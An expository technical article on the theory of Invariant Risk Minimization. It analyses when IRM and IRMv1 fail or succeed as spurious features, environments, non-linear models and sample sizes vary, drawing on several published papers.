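More environments of the same kind would not help. In each environment, the quantity that the penalty squares is linear in the colour's error rate, so if it is zero at two different rates, it is zero at all of them. Two environments are therefore enough to determine which predictors have zero penalty. Adding any number of environments with a colour error rate below 0.28 leaves IRMv1's choice unchanged. IRMv1 would choose correctly only if the average error rate were between about 0.29 and 0.71, where colour is too weak a signal to lower the training loss.

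The extra solutions exist under squared error only if X1 differs from the label less than 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). Kamath and colleagues found the same failure under the logistic loss below about 7.7%. Colored MNIST, the showcase problem, is outside both ranges at 25%, but its idealised version would have been a counterexample with label noise below these thresholds.

### The gap between linear and full IRM

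The original IRM constraint rejects the bad predictor. The predictor's output depends on whether the digit and the colour agree, so the constraint requires the average label in each case to match across environments. When the digit points to +1 and the colour to −1, the average label is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second, which violates the constraint. The bad predictor outputs 0.29 for these images in both environments, which is too low. When both signals point to +1, it outputs 0.96, which is slightly too high, since the true averages are 0.95 and 0.93. IRMv1 accepts the predictor because these errors cancel in the one average it checks. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* says IRM's "fundamental design flaw" is that its invariance breaks so easily once the final predictor has to be linear.

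Real networks show the same failure in a milder form. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST a hundred times with random settings. With the original 25% label noise, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. With the noise levels of the counterexample, the two did about equally well, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 would do worse. The failure was more visible in a network that processed the digit and the colour separately, a setup closer to the two-covariate problem.

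Tuning λ doesn't help in the idealised case, because the right and wrong predictors both have zero penalty and the wrong one has the lower training loss. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore added a third term, which penalises differences in risk between environments. The right predictor has a loss of 0.18 in both training environments, while the wrong one has losses of 0.15 and 0.17, so the new term penalises only the wrong one. Chen and colleagues prove that adding this term restores the correct set of invariant predictors for every level of label noise in the two-covariate problem.

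This fix depends on the outcome being equally noisy in every environment. In the earlier example with σ² = 10 and 20, the correct predictor has risks of 10 and 20, while the ERM predictor has risks of 0.92 and 0.96, so a penalty on differences in risk would favour the ERM predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues criticised invariant causal prediction for requiring equal noise, and this fix reintroduces a similar requirement.

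Small errors in the data can also make IRM fail. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which linear IRM finds the right predictor and shifted the probabilities by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error. After the shift, zero was the only linear predictor that satisfied the exact constraint in all three. The shift had little effect on IRMv1 at small λ, but as λ rose, its solution abruptly collapsed to the zero predictor.

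### Choosing between two invariant predictors

The original IRM objective can also fail with two covariates, even when it correctly identifies every invariant predictor. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, X1 and X2 each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the outcome is −1 or 1. In every environment, the average outcome is 0.3·X1 for a given X1 and 0.3·X2 for a given X2. Each covariate alone therefore gives an invariant predictor, but no invariant predictor uses both, because the average outcome given both varies between environments.

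IRM selects whichever of the two predictors has the lower training loss. X1 is zero a third of the time in every environment, so its predictor always has a loss of 0.47. How often X2 is zero varies between environments. If it is zero 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other, its predictor has losses of about 0.460 and 0.464, so IRM selects it. But in an environment where X2 is almost always zero, X2 provides almost no information, and its predictor's loss approaches 0.5, the same as always predicting zero. A blood marker could have this problem if a high reading meant the same thing in every hospital but very few patients in some hospitals had one.

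The small difference between 0.47 and 0.5 is the whole benefit of using X1. Adding training environments would help only if X2 were zero more often in them. IRM's constraint requires a feature's meaning to stay the same, but the out-of-distribution risk also depends on how often the feature is informative.

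## How many environments are needed as spurious features multiply

Each training environment gives IRMv1 only one equation, so with d covariates and E environments, the linear predictors with zero penalty usually form a surface of d − E dimensions. With two covariates and two environments, they are a few isolated points. Adding a third covariate without adding an environment turns these points into curves.

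### Three covariates, two environments

Yin, Wang and Blei (2023), in *Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogeneous Environments*, work out these curves for a small example. The outcome is Y = 3X1 + 2X2 + noise, where X1 and X2 are independent causes. X3 is an effect of Y, so the correct coefficients are (3, 2, 0). The two environments differ in the means and variances of the causes, in how strongly Y affects X3, and in the noise in X3.

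In each environment, the predictors with zero penalty form an ellipsoid, because the quadratic part of the surface's equation is the average squared prediction, which is always positive. (Yin and colleagues mistakenly call one of the surfaces a hyperboloid.) The two ellipsoids intersect in two closed curves, one through the causal coefficients and the other through the zero predictor.

Every point on either curve has zero penalty in both environments, but most are bad predictors. For example, (2.49, −1.87, 0) has the correct coefficient of zero on X3 but the wrong sign on X2. Only the risk term can distinguish such points from the causal coefficients. Minimising risk along the curves would nearly recover those coefficients in this example, giving about (2.93, 1.79, 0.03), with a mean squared error of 0.97 compared with 1 for the causal coefficients. But when λ is large, the penalty pulls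 an optimiser onto the nearest part of a curve much more strongly than the risk term then pulls it along the curve.

This may be why IRMv1 did badly when Yin and colleagues tested it on this kind of data. They used two environments with 10,000 examples each, ran ten trials, and reported IRMv1's results for the best of three penalty weights. The coefficients from IRMv1 were wrong by 2.12 on average, and those from ERM by 0.31. Setting all three coefficients to zero would have given an error of 1.67. The IRMv1 results also varied a lot between trials, which Yin and colleagues interpret as convergence to different minima of the penalty.

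However, in another test case with four covariates and still only two environments, IRMv1 had an error of just 0.02. The causes had the same distribution in both environments, and a single parameter controlled both the noise in Y and the strength of Y's effect on the spurious covariate. From counting equations and unknowns, we would expect a worse result than in the three-covariate case, so the count can't be the whole explanation.

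### The original guarantee

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that enough environments will rule out all the false solutions of a linear problem. If a representation of rank r supports an invariant predictor in the training environments, that predictor is invariant in every possible environment, provided that

E > d − r + d/r

and the environments are sufficiently different from one another.

The formula comes from counting dimensions. If a wrong predictor looks invariant in training, Φ must discard the direction of each environment's gradient at that predictor. A representation of rank r can discard only d − r independent directions, so the E gradients must all lie in a space of that dimension, which imposes r(E − d + r) conditions. The wrong predictor has only d adjustable coefficients, so it normally cannot meet more than d conditions. Rearranging r(E − d + r) > d gives the formula.

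| Covariates (d) | Rank (r) | d − r + d/r | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,090 | 1,091 |

The first row covers the example with one cause and one effect. Two environments were enough there, so the guarantee can require twice as many as are needed. In the last row, the guarantee requires more environments than there are covariates. Few real datasets come from a thousand hospitals, and even fewer come from a thousand that all differ in useful ways.

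Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem "pessimistic" and note that two environments often sufficed in their experiments. The theorem gives a sufficient number of environments, but it doesn't show that IRM fails with fewer.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that the theorem doesn't connect the rank of Φ to the objective that IRM minimises, so nothing guarantees that training will find a representation of the desired rank. Their other objection is that the theorem depends on d, which can be far larger than the number of features that matter.

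### A threshold at the number of spurious features

Rosenfeld and colleagues replaced d with the number of spurious features, d_e, and also proved a result in the other direction. In their model, nature first draws a label y, which is +1 or −1. It then draws the features from normal distributions:

- The invariant features have mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c², the same in every environment.
- The spurious features have mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², which can both change between environments. Here μ_e is a vector with d_e entries, one for each spurious feature.

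The learner receives only covariates x, which mix the features without losing information. The theorem assumes that this mixing is linear. Data within each environment is unlimited.

Under these assumptions, the theorem shows that if E > d_e, then, barring coincidences, every useful linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the spurious features. If E ≤ d_e and the vectors μ_e are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some representation that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor, so even an exact solution to the IRM objective uses spurious features.

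The number of covariates doesn't appear in this result. If 1,000 covariates are mixtures of three invariant features and six spurious ones, the threshold is seven environments, whereas the earlier formula, with r = 3, gives 1,331.

### How unstable features combine into a stable one

The proof for E ≤ d_e constructs a mixture of spurious features that looks invariant. It uses the fact that if a normally distributed feature has mean m when y = 1, mean −m when y = −1, and variance v in both cases, the best weight on it is 2m/v. A feature therefore looks invariant if m/v is the same in every environment.

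Here is a case with two spurious features and two environments. The means are those for y = 1.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Means of the two features | 2 and 1 | 0 and 5 |
| Variance of each feature | 1 | 2 |
| Best weights on the two features | 4 and 2 | 0 and 5 |
| Mean of the mixture (0.6 × first + 0.8 × second) | 2 | 4 |
| Variance of the mixture | 1 | 2 |
| Best weight on the mixture | 4 | 4 |

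The best weights on the separate features differ between the environments, and IRM should detect this kind of instability. But the best weight on the mixture is 4 in both environments. If Φ outputs the mixture, retraining the final predictor on either environment leaves that weight at 4, so the constraint holds.

To build such a mixture in general, one looks for a direction p in the space of spurious features such that

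p·μ_e = σ_e² · μ̃ in every training environment,

where μ̃ is a constant. This gives E linear equations for the d_e entries of p. They have a solution whenever E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent, so a learner with many spurious features can nearly always find one. In a third environment with means 3 and 0 and variance 1, the best weight on the mixture in the table would be 3.6, which would reveal that it is spurious.

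Such a mixture can also predict very well in training. The mixture in the table, used alone, classifies 97.7% of examples correctly in the first environment and 99.8% in the second. If the invariant features gave 84% accuracy, this spurious-only predictor would satisfy the constraint and beat the best invariant predictor in both environments. If the spurious means then changed sign, its accuracy would fall to 2.3% and 0.2%. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a spurious-only predictor has lower error than the best invariant predictor in any environment where σ_e·μ̃ exceeds the length of μ_c divided by σ_c, as long as the two labels are not too unequal in frequency.

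They also simulated how this advantage fades as environments accumulate, drawing the means μ_e at random around a common centre and calculating the strength of the best surviving mixture. With a variance of 1, this strength closely followed √(d_e − E), and the mixture stopped beating the invariant features at around d_e − d_c environments. With 100 spurious features and ten invariant ones, that would take about 90 environments. The advantage shrinks slowly before then, and after 50 environments the best mixture would still be more than twice as strong as the invariant features.

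### The threshold in a simulation

Rosenfeld and colleagues then trained IRM on data from their model, with three invariant and six spurious features. The invariant features allowed an accuracy of 71.9%, while the spurious features allowed 99.8% on new data from environments like the training ones. Relying only on the invariant features, as IRM is meant to do, therefore lowered accuracy in such environments by nearly 28 percentage points. For the test, they reversed the sign of the spurious means in new environments.

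With six or fewer environments, IRM mostly behaved like ERM, doing well when the spurious relationships persisted and failing catastrophically when they reversed. With more than six, its accuracy after the reversal rose sharply, nearly matching that of the best invariant predictor. The earlier formula would have required ten environments here.

The simulation is good evidence for the threshold, but it makes IRM look more reliable than it is. Training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the experimenters tuned λ and the learning rate carefully, and they looked for one setting that gave reasonable results in all five runs. A user without the reversed test data would have found that setting harder to choose.

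In some runs, IRM found the invariant solution with only six environments, even though the theorem implies that a spurious solution has a lower risk in that case. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that when E = d_e, the spurious solution is a single point rather than a surface, so the optimiser may not find it.

### A correction of one environment

When the variances differ between environments, the first half of the theorem slightly understates how many environments are needed. Its proof assumes that a certain ratio, calculated from the means and variances, is not the same for every environment, and Rosenfeld and colleagues treat exceptions as coincidences. But with exactly d_e + 1 environments, the ratio is always the same, because the means satisfy only one linear relationship.

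An example with one spurious feature and two environments shows that this matters. Let the invariant feature have mean 0.5 and variance 1. Let the spurious feature have mean 1.5 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 2.5 and variance 2 in the second. Now add the two features and double the result:

- In the first environment, this score has mean 4 and variance 8.
- In the second, it has mean 6 and variance 12.

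The best weight on the score, 2m/v, is 1 in both environments, so the score satisfies the IRM constraint. It is right 92% of the time in the first environment and 96% in the second, compared with 69% for the invariant feature alone. IRM would therefore choose it, even though E is greater than d_e. If the spurious mean in the first environment changed from 1.5 to −1.5, the score would be right only 24% of the time.

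A third environment would normally rule this score out. In general, d_e + 2 environments are enough when both the means and the variances vary, and d_e + 1 are enough when only the means do. The extra environment hardly matters with a hundred spurious features, but with one it raises the number from two to three. The larger number needn't conflict with the simulation, since any solution left over at d_e + 1 environments would again be an isolated point that an optimiser could miss.

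### Does the threshold depend on simple noise?

In the model above, all the spurious features in an environment have the same variance and are uncorrelated given the label. Real features rarely meet these conditions, and more varied differences between environments might help IRM. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Iterative Feature Matching* by letting the variances and correlations of the spurious features change at random from one environment to the next.

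IRM can fail when the number of environments, E, is no larger than the number of spurious features, d_e. If the spurious features' means in the different environments are linearly independent, there is a purely spurious feature with the same best weight in every environment. IRM can prefer this feature to the invariant ones if it separates the labels better in training. A similar lower bound holds for ERM. In some problems with E ≤ d_e, any linear classifier that reaches a certain accuracy in training does no better than chance once the spurious means are reversed.

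A different method could use the extra variation. It compares the distributions of features directly, and the number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with d_e. The data therefore contained information that IRM's constraint failed to use.

### Many spurious features that vary together

The threshold assumes that the spurious means point in a new direction in each environment. With many copies of the two-variable example, two environments were still enough, because all the changes between environments came from a single noise level, σ².

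The same is true when all the spurious covariates are effects of one outcome. Let X1 be a vector of independent causes, each with variance σ², and let Y = β·X1 + N, where N is noise with variance σ². Let X2 = αY + M, where α is a vector of constants and M is a vector of noise with covariance matrix S. Only σ² differs between the two environments.

For a linear predictor a·X1 + b·X2, write s for α·b, the total extent to which it relies on Y through X2. The same calculation as in the two-variable example shows that the penalty is zero when

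σ²[(a + sβ)·(a + (s − 1)β) + s(s − 1)] + bᵀSb = 0.

With two different noise levels, the bracket and the last term, bᵀSb, must again each be zero. If every direction in X2 contains some noise of its own, bᵀSb is zero only if b = 0, so every spurious weight must be zero.

Two equations can determine thousands of weights here because bᵀSb is a sum of squares. When the noise terms are independent, it is the sum of each squared weight times its noise variance. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so setting bᵀSb to zero imposes thousands of constraints at once.

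The weights on the causes remain partly undetermined. With b = 0, the bracket reduces to a·(a − β) = 0, which describes a sphere with the zero predictor and β at opposite ends of a diameter. If β = (3, 2), it is a circle that also contains (3, 0) and (0, 2), the predictors that use only one cause. All of these predictors ignore X2, and minimising the risk term selects β, which has the lowest error among them.

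With many spurious covariates, two environments still identify the right answer, but IRMv1 needs a much larger penalty weight to get close to it because the penalty becomes less sensitive. Suppose there is one cause and X2 contains k measurements of Y, each with independent noise of variance 1. Their average measures Y with noise variance 1/k, so a predictor can rely on Y to the extent s while bᵀSb is only s²/k. λ must grow in proportion to k² to hold that reliance at a given small level. At noise levels of 10 and 20 and λ = 1,000,000, the total weight left on the spurious covariates is about 0.026 when there is one of them and about 0.12 when there are ten.

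### Counting the ways things vary

The same thing happens inside the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Write a score as a·z_c + g·z_e, where z_c and z_e are the invariant and spurious features and a and g are vectors of weights. If the two labels are equally common, the score has zero penalty when its variance is twice its mean. Collecting the invariant terms, which are the same everywhere, into a constant C gives

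σ_e²|g|² − 2g·μ_e = C in every environment.

If only the variance σ_e² changes and μ_e stays fixed, subtracting one environment's equation from another's leaves |g|² = 0. Two environments are then enough for any number of spurious features. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its failure result requires linearly independent means, and here every environment has the same mean.

If the means also shift in one direction, the equation has one more unknown quantity, the component of g in that direction, and a third environment is needed to determine it. Each further independent direction adds another. For 100 spurious features, barring coincidences, the numbers are:

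| What changes between environments | Environments that suffice |
|---|---|
| Variance only | 2 |
| Variance, and means in 1 direction | 3 |
| Variance, and means in 5 directions | 7 |
| Variance, and means in all 100 directions | 102 |

The number of independent directions in which the spurious relationships vary determines how many environments IRM needs. The number of spurious features only sets an upper limit on the number of directions, and the number of covariates does not appear in this table.

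This explains an early success that the thresholds alone would not predict. Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on simulated data with ten causes and ten effects, using only three environments. Their own formula, with r = 10, would require 13. IRM recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM in all eight versions of the experiment, including some with hidden common causes and some with scrambled covariates, and usually by orders of magnitude. But the three environments differed only in a single number, which set the noise levels, so the problem had 20 covariates but one source of variation.

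It is harder to know which case a real dataset resembles. Suppose 20 columns of a hospital table have unstable links with the diagnosis. If the links vary because some hospitals see sicker patients, one underlying factor moves all 20 together, and a handful of hospitals might be enough. If each column depends on a separate local habit of testing or record-keeping, IRM could need 22 hospitals. The number of columns doesn't distinguish the two cases, and neither does data from only three hospitals, because three points always lie in a plane.

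In a talk on their paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested that, under the right assumptions, the number of environments needed might grow only with the square root or even the logarithm of d_e. Later methods need fewer environments because they use more of the data than IRM does. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), for example, combines information from several outcome classes.

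## Non-linear models: predictors that only look invariant

The thresholds in the previous section assume that Φ is linear, so the environments' equations have a fixed number of coefficients to determine. A neural network can compute almost any function of the covariates, so there is no comparable number of unknowns to count against the equations. IRM's inventors hoped to show that each environment would still remove one degree of freedom, but they could not find a suitable condition on the environments and left the problem open. The game version of IRM finds non-linear predictors that are invariant across the training environments, but *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that nothing guarantees they stay invariant in other environments.

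### A false invariance with one spurious feature

The problem can appear with a single spurious feature. Let the label y be +1 or −1, equally often, and let the spurious feature z be normally distributed with variance 1. Its mean is y in one training environment and 2y in the other. The best linear weight on z is 2 in the first environment and 4 in the second, so linear IRM correctly discards z.

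Now let Φ output sin(πz/3). This wave is symmetric about z = 1.5, halfway between the means 1 and 2, so when y = 1 its values have the same distribution in both environments. It is also symmetric about −1.5, so the same holds when y = −1. The feature and the label therefore have the same joint distribution in both environments, so Φ satisfies the original IRM constraint exactly.

The sign of this feature matches the label 81.9% of the time in both environments. In a new environment with means of 4 and −4, it matches only 18.1% of the time, even though z itself would predict the label almost perfectly there.

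A third environment with means of 3 and −3 would expose the sine feature, whose sign would then be right half the time. But a flexible model can always find another feature that looks invariant. In the Gaussian model from the previous section, a theorem of Lyapunov's implies that for any finite number of environments with different means, there is a region of the spurious-feature space that contains examples with y = 1 slightly more often than examples with y = −1, with each rate the same in every training environment. Adding a feature that indicates whether an example is in this region to the invariant features lowers the training loss without violating the constraint, though the region may be very complicated and the gain tiny.

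### A predictor that switches outside the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a different kind of failure for the same Gaussian model, in which the covariates may now be any invertible function of the invariant and spurious features. They construct a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the best invariant predictor in training and like ERM in environments far from the training ones. With a variance of 1 for the spurious features, the construction is:

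1. In the space of spurious features, draw a ball around each training environment's mean, μ_e, and another around −μ_e, where the examples with the opposite label lie. Give each ball a radius of √(ε·d_e), where ε is a number greater than 1.
2. If an example falls inside any ball, let Φ output its invariant features, with zeros in place of its spurious features.
3. If it falls outside all the balls, let Φ output all its features.
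4. Use the ERM weights as the final predictor everywhere.

The zeros contribute nothing to the prediction, so inside the balls this is the best invariant predictor. Outside them, it is the ERM predictor.

Almost all the training data lie inside the balls when d_e is large. An example's squared distance from its own mean is a sum of d_e terms that average 1, so it is usually close to d_e. At ε = 2, the squared radius is 2d_e. To miss its ball, an example has to be twice as far away as usual in squared distance, and this becomes rarer as the number of terms grows. Rosenfeld and colleagues bound the probability by

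p = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

At ε = 2, this is exp(−d_e/8). The exact probabilities, from the chi-squared distribution, are much smaller still:

| Spurious features (d_e) | Bound p | Exact probability of missing the ball | p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.029 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.024 | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |
| 100 | 4 in a million | about 1 in 85 million | about 10⁻¹¹ |

### Why the penalty almost vanishes

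The penalty in this theorem is the squared gradient of the risk with respect to all the final weights, which is a stricter check than IRMv1's single derivative. For the logistic loss, each example contributes its prediction error multiplied by its features. Inside the balls, the spurious features have been replaced by zeros, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. Outside, the prediction error is at most 1, and at most a fraction p of the examples are there. The gradient is therefore at most p times the typical size of the features, and squaring it gives a penalty of order p². (The proof treats the gradient for the invariant weights as exactly zero. Outside the balls it need not be, but it is also of order p, so the conclusion holds.)

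The size of the features adds a factor that grows only in proportion to d_e and the average squared length of the means. This can't offset the exponential fall in p², so with 100 spurious features the penalty is practically zero.

A larger λ could in principle still rule the predictor out. Using the spurious features outside the balls will often lower the training loss there. This reduction is proportional to p, while the penalty is proportional to p², so for small p the reduction outweighs the penalty unless λ is at least of order 1/p, ignoring the factor for feature size. The required λ therefore does grow exponentially with dimension, but the relevant dimension is again d_e, the number of spurious features.

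### What happens in a new environment

Suppose that d_e = 100 and ε = 2, and that the new environment's mean is a distance D from the centre of one of the balls. The squared distance of a new example from that centre averages D² + 100, while the squared radius is 200. At D = 15, the average is 325, and fewer than one example in 10,000 would land inside that ball. Training environments could be nearly this far from each other. If their means were drawn independently with a variance of 1 in each coordinate, two of them would typically be about 14 apart. Almost all examples from another environment of the same kind would then fall outside the balls, and the predictor would behave there like ERM.

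The theorem requires a larger distance. With ten training environments, the new mean must be about 39 from every centre for the theorem to guarantee that at most 1% of examples land inside a ball. The proof overestimates how far the examples spread in any one direction, so the failure begins much closer to the training data than the theorem requires.

If the spurious relationships reverse in the new environment, the predictor can do far worse than chance. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider a new mean that is a negative combination of the training means, and they assume that ERM's spurious weights were reasonably predictive in every training environment. If the reversal is strong enough, the average score of a positive example is at least two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the predictor gets more than 97.5% of examples wrong, minus the small share that land inside the balls.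 They roughly estimate that the strength of a reversed signal grows in proportion to d_e, while the strength needed for this failure grows only like d_c + √d_e, so the failure is more likely when there are many spurious features.

The predictor fails only if the new environment's mean is both reversed and far from every ball. If the mean were exactly opposite to that of a training environment, the new examples would land in the existing balls, because there is a ball around −μ_e as well as μ_e. The predictor would then ignore the spurious features and do well.

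### Would training find such a predictor?

The theorem proves that this predictor exists and has a good score, but not that gradient descent would find it. With 100 spurious features, a training set of a million examples would almost certainly contain none outside the balls. The data would then not determine whether the network switches to the spurious features there. That would depend on the architecture, the starting weights and how the network extrapolates.

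The same argument applies to almost any method that evaluates predictors only on training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend it to a method that penalises differences in risk between environments. The constructed predictor differs from the invariant one on at most a fraction p of examples, so the variance of its error rates across environments is at most of order p². The theorem is therefore stronger evidence of a limit on what training data can establish than of a defect in IRM's penalty. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM fundamentally does not improve on ERM in this setting, which is too strong as a prediction about trained networks. Their training experiment used only the linear version of the model.

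*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) studies what gradient descent learns in a two-layer convolutional network trained on data with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and noise. Starting from small random weights with a heavy IRMv1 penalty, the network learns almost nothing about either feature, however many environments there are. If ERM has already trained the network, the next IRMv1 step strengthens the invariant feature and weakens the spurious one. But if ERM has barely learned the invariant feature, that step weakens it further.

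None of these outcomes resembles the predictor with the balls, but this is only weak evidence that training avoids that predictor, because the results after ERM training assume a network with linear activations, which could not represent the balls. The analysis does show that IRMv1 can fail simply because it starts from poor features.

A spurious predictor can also pass the test in a simpler way, by predicting almost perfectly in every training environment, and ordinary training could easily find such a predictor. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the training risks sum to at most δ, the IRMv1 penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the derivative of the risk can change as the predictions are rescaled. This is because risk cannot be negative, and a smooth curve that never goes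 below zero can't be steep where it is close to zero. The penalty is therefore small whether or not the spurious relationship would hold in other environments.

This bound matters most when labels are clean and the training environments are similar. In Colored MNIST, any predictor that generalises within the training environments has a risk well above zero because of the 25% label noise, so the bound allows a large penalty. This may partly explain why IRM could distinguish colour from shape there.

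### When non-linear IRM does work

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a positive result without assuming linearity or normal distributions. They split the covariates into two blocks, X1 and X2. The possible environments are all the distributions in which the outcome has one fixed relationship with X1, so X2 can relate to the outcome in any way at all. For squared error, they assume that:

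- every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all possible environments;
- the training environments together cover every region of possible values of X1;
- Φ has more output dimensions than there are covariates in X1;
- the probability density of the outcome given X1 is continuous.

Under these conditions, every exact solution of the original two-level IRM problem has the lowest possible out-of-distribution risk. In the version for classification, the last condition is instead that at least two labels are possible at every value of X1.

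The proof first shows that no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than predicting the average outcome given X1. This is because X2 is noise unrelated to the outcome in some possible environment, so no predictor can benefit from using it there.

It then shows that a representation invariant across all environments must ignore X2. Suppose changing X2 from a to b changes Φ for some value of X1. One can build an environment in which X2 equals a when the outcome falls in some range and b otherwise, and a second environment with a and b swapped. When Φ takes the value that goes with a, the outcome is always in the range in the first environment and always outside it in the second, so Φ is not invariant. With X2 excluded, minimising the training risk gives the average outcome given X1, provided the training data cover X1.

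The result depends mostly on the condition that training invariances hold everywhere. The sine feature violates this condition because, combined with the invariant features, it forms a continuous representation that is invariant across both training environments but fails in a third. The linear mixtures from the previous section violate it too. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that nobody has found sufficient conditions for it in their general setting. Kamath and colleagues had already noted that IRM can fail when the training environments allow more invariant predictors than the full set of environments does. Their proof that two environments are almost always enough relied on there being a finite number of ways to group the inputs, but continuous covariates allow infinitely many.

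This theorem is compatible with the failure result because Toyota and Fukumizu assume that the constraint holds exactly and don't analyse IRMv1, while Rosenfeld and colleagues study a penalty that allows small violations. In the Gaussian model, a few examples always fall outside the balls, so the constructed predictor slightly violates the exact constraint. If the data had no tails and every training example lay inside a ball, the violation would disappear. A version of the predictor with smoothed edges would then be invariant in the training environments but not in others, and the theorem's main condition would fail. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* makes the related point that one can only check invariance where the environments overlap, because an environment's relationship between covariates and outcome is unconstrained where it has no data.

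Toyota and Fukumizu's conditions do not include the total number of covariates or the number of environments. The only explicit condition on dimension is that the feature space be larger than X1, which a network's designer can usually arrange. But a larger feature space also makes it harder to meet the condition that training invariances hold everywhere, because there are more representations to rule out. The number of environments matters only through its effect on that condition, and the theorem gives no way to calculate how many would be enough.

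Lu and colleagues obtain a guarantee for non-linear models by assuming more about how the data arise. In their model, hidden variables generate the covariates and, given the outcome and the environment, these hidden variables follow a distribution from a broad family that includes the normal distribution. They prove that, under further conditions, one can recover the hidden variables up to simple transformations, identify which of them directly cause the outcome, and train a predictor on those alone. Their method learns the representation separately from the predictor, so it does not rely on IRM's penalty to distinguish invariant features from spurious ones.

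## Limited data and large models: when the penalty stops discriminating

Most of the results so far assume unlimited data in each environment, which makes the penalty exact. In practice, the penalty is an estimate from n training examples. Sampling error makes it harder to see the difference in penalty between good and bad predictors, and a model large enough to fit every example can remove that difference.

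### How many examples IRM needs

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares the amounts of data that ERM and IRM need. Its main results concern a finite list of |H| candidate predictors. With probability at least 1 − δ, ERM comes within ν of the lowest risk on the list if

n > (8L²/ν²) · log(2|H|/δ),

where L is the largest possible loss. For linear problems with unstable features, IRM's coefficients come within a distance √ε of the right ones if

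n > (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2|H|/δ),

where L′ is the largest possible derivative of the loss with respect to the dummy multiplier, and IRM accepts only predictors with an estimated penalty of at most ε/2.

The number of covariates affects the sufficient n through |H|. If each of d coefficients can take 1,000 values, |H| is 1,000^d and its logarithm is about 6.9d, so the sufficient n grows only in proportion to d when everything else stays fixed. It grows faster with precision, because halving the distance to the right coefficients means dividing ε by four, which multiplies the sufficient n by 16.

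ERM's bound has no such fourth power, but it applies to a different target. When some covariates are effects of the outcome, or share a hidden cause with it, the predictor with the lowest training risk uses them, so more data only brings ERM closer to the wrong predictor.

IRM's guarantee requires that the list contain the right predictor and exclude anything close to the zero predictor. The number of environments must also grow in proportion to d, the number of covariates, for linear relationships, and to d^p for polynomials of degree p. For a cubic relationship with 30 covariates, that means on the order of 27,000 environments.

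IRM has no advantage under covariate shift, where the distribution of the covariates changes between environments but the average outcome for given values of all the covariates stays the same. No covariate needs to be discarded, so both methods converge to the same predictor, and their bounds on n are almost equal when there are many candidates.

The same paper tested these predictions on four versions of Colored MNIST. In the covariate-shift version, the labels have no added noise, and the link between colour and label comes from choosing which images to keep. In the confounded version, the random event that flips a label also influences the colour. The anti-causal version is the original, where the colour depends on the label. The table gives test error, with ERM first and IRM second.

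| Version | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 60,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 47.3%, 42.8% | 15.8%, 14.8% | 8.2%, 9.6% |
| Confounded | 65.2%, 65.6% | 66.9%, 59.3% | 67.6%, 44.9% |
| Anti-causal | 78.0%, 77.1% | 74.7%, 60.4% | 72.0%, 32.8% |
| Confounded and anti-causal | 65.4%, 67.0% | 62.1%, 51.5% | 59.7%, 32.8% |

With 1,000 examples, IRM was no better than ERM in the three versions where it should have been, and with 5,000 the two were still about equal. IRM's success on Colored MNIST therefore depended on having tens of thousands of images as well as only one spurious feature. Even with 60,000 images, IRM's error in the confounded version was close to that of guessing.

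The paper also reports linear regressions with two environments and ten covariates, five of which cause the outcome. Here the measure is the squared distance between the estimated and correct coefficients, averaged over 25 trials, again with ERM first.

| Version | 50 examples | 500 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.65, 0.57 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.018, 0.035 |
| Confounded | 1.48, 0.59 | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.07, 0.07 |
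| Anti-causal | 1.57, 0.82 | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.77, 0.54 |
| Confounded and anti-causal | 1.81, 1.13 | 0.83, 0.67 | 0.74, 0.58 |

As n grew, IRM kept an advantage in the two versions whose covariates included effects of the outcome, but lost it in the purely confounded version because ERM's bias there is small. IRM's gains at 50 examples may have little to do with invariance, since ERM was an exact least-squares fit while IRM took a fixed number of gradient steps, which can itself reduce overfitting.

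In the anti-causal version, IRM's error fell to about 0.53 with 1,000 examples and then stopped falling. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped. The experiment had only two environments, far fewer than the guarantee requires, and the largest penalty weight available was 0.1, which may have been too small to remove the effects.

### A perfect fit has zero penalty

These bounds are useful when n is large compared with the complexity of the model. At the other extreme, the model fits every training example exactly, which is called interpolation. With squared error, each example contributes

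2 × (prediction − outcome) × prediction

to the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty. If every prediction equals its outcome, every contribution is zero, and so is the average in each environment. The estimated penalty is then zero whatever features the model uses and however large λ is. Splitting each batch in half, the remedy for noisy estimates, doesn't help, because both halves give exactly zero. The true penalty could still be large, but only new examples from the same environments would reveal it.

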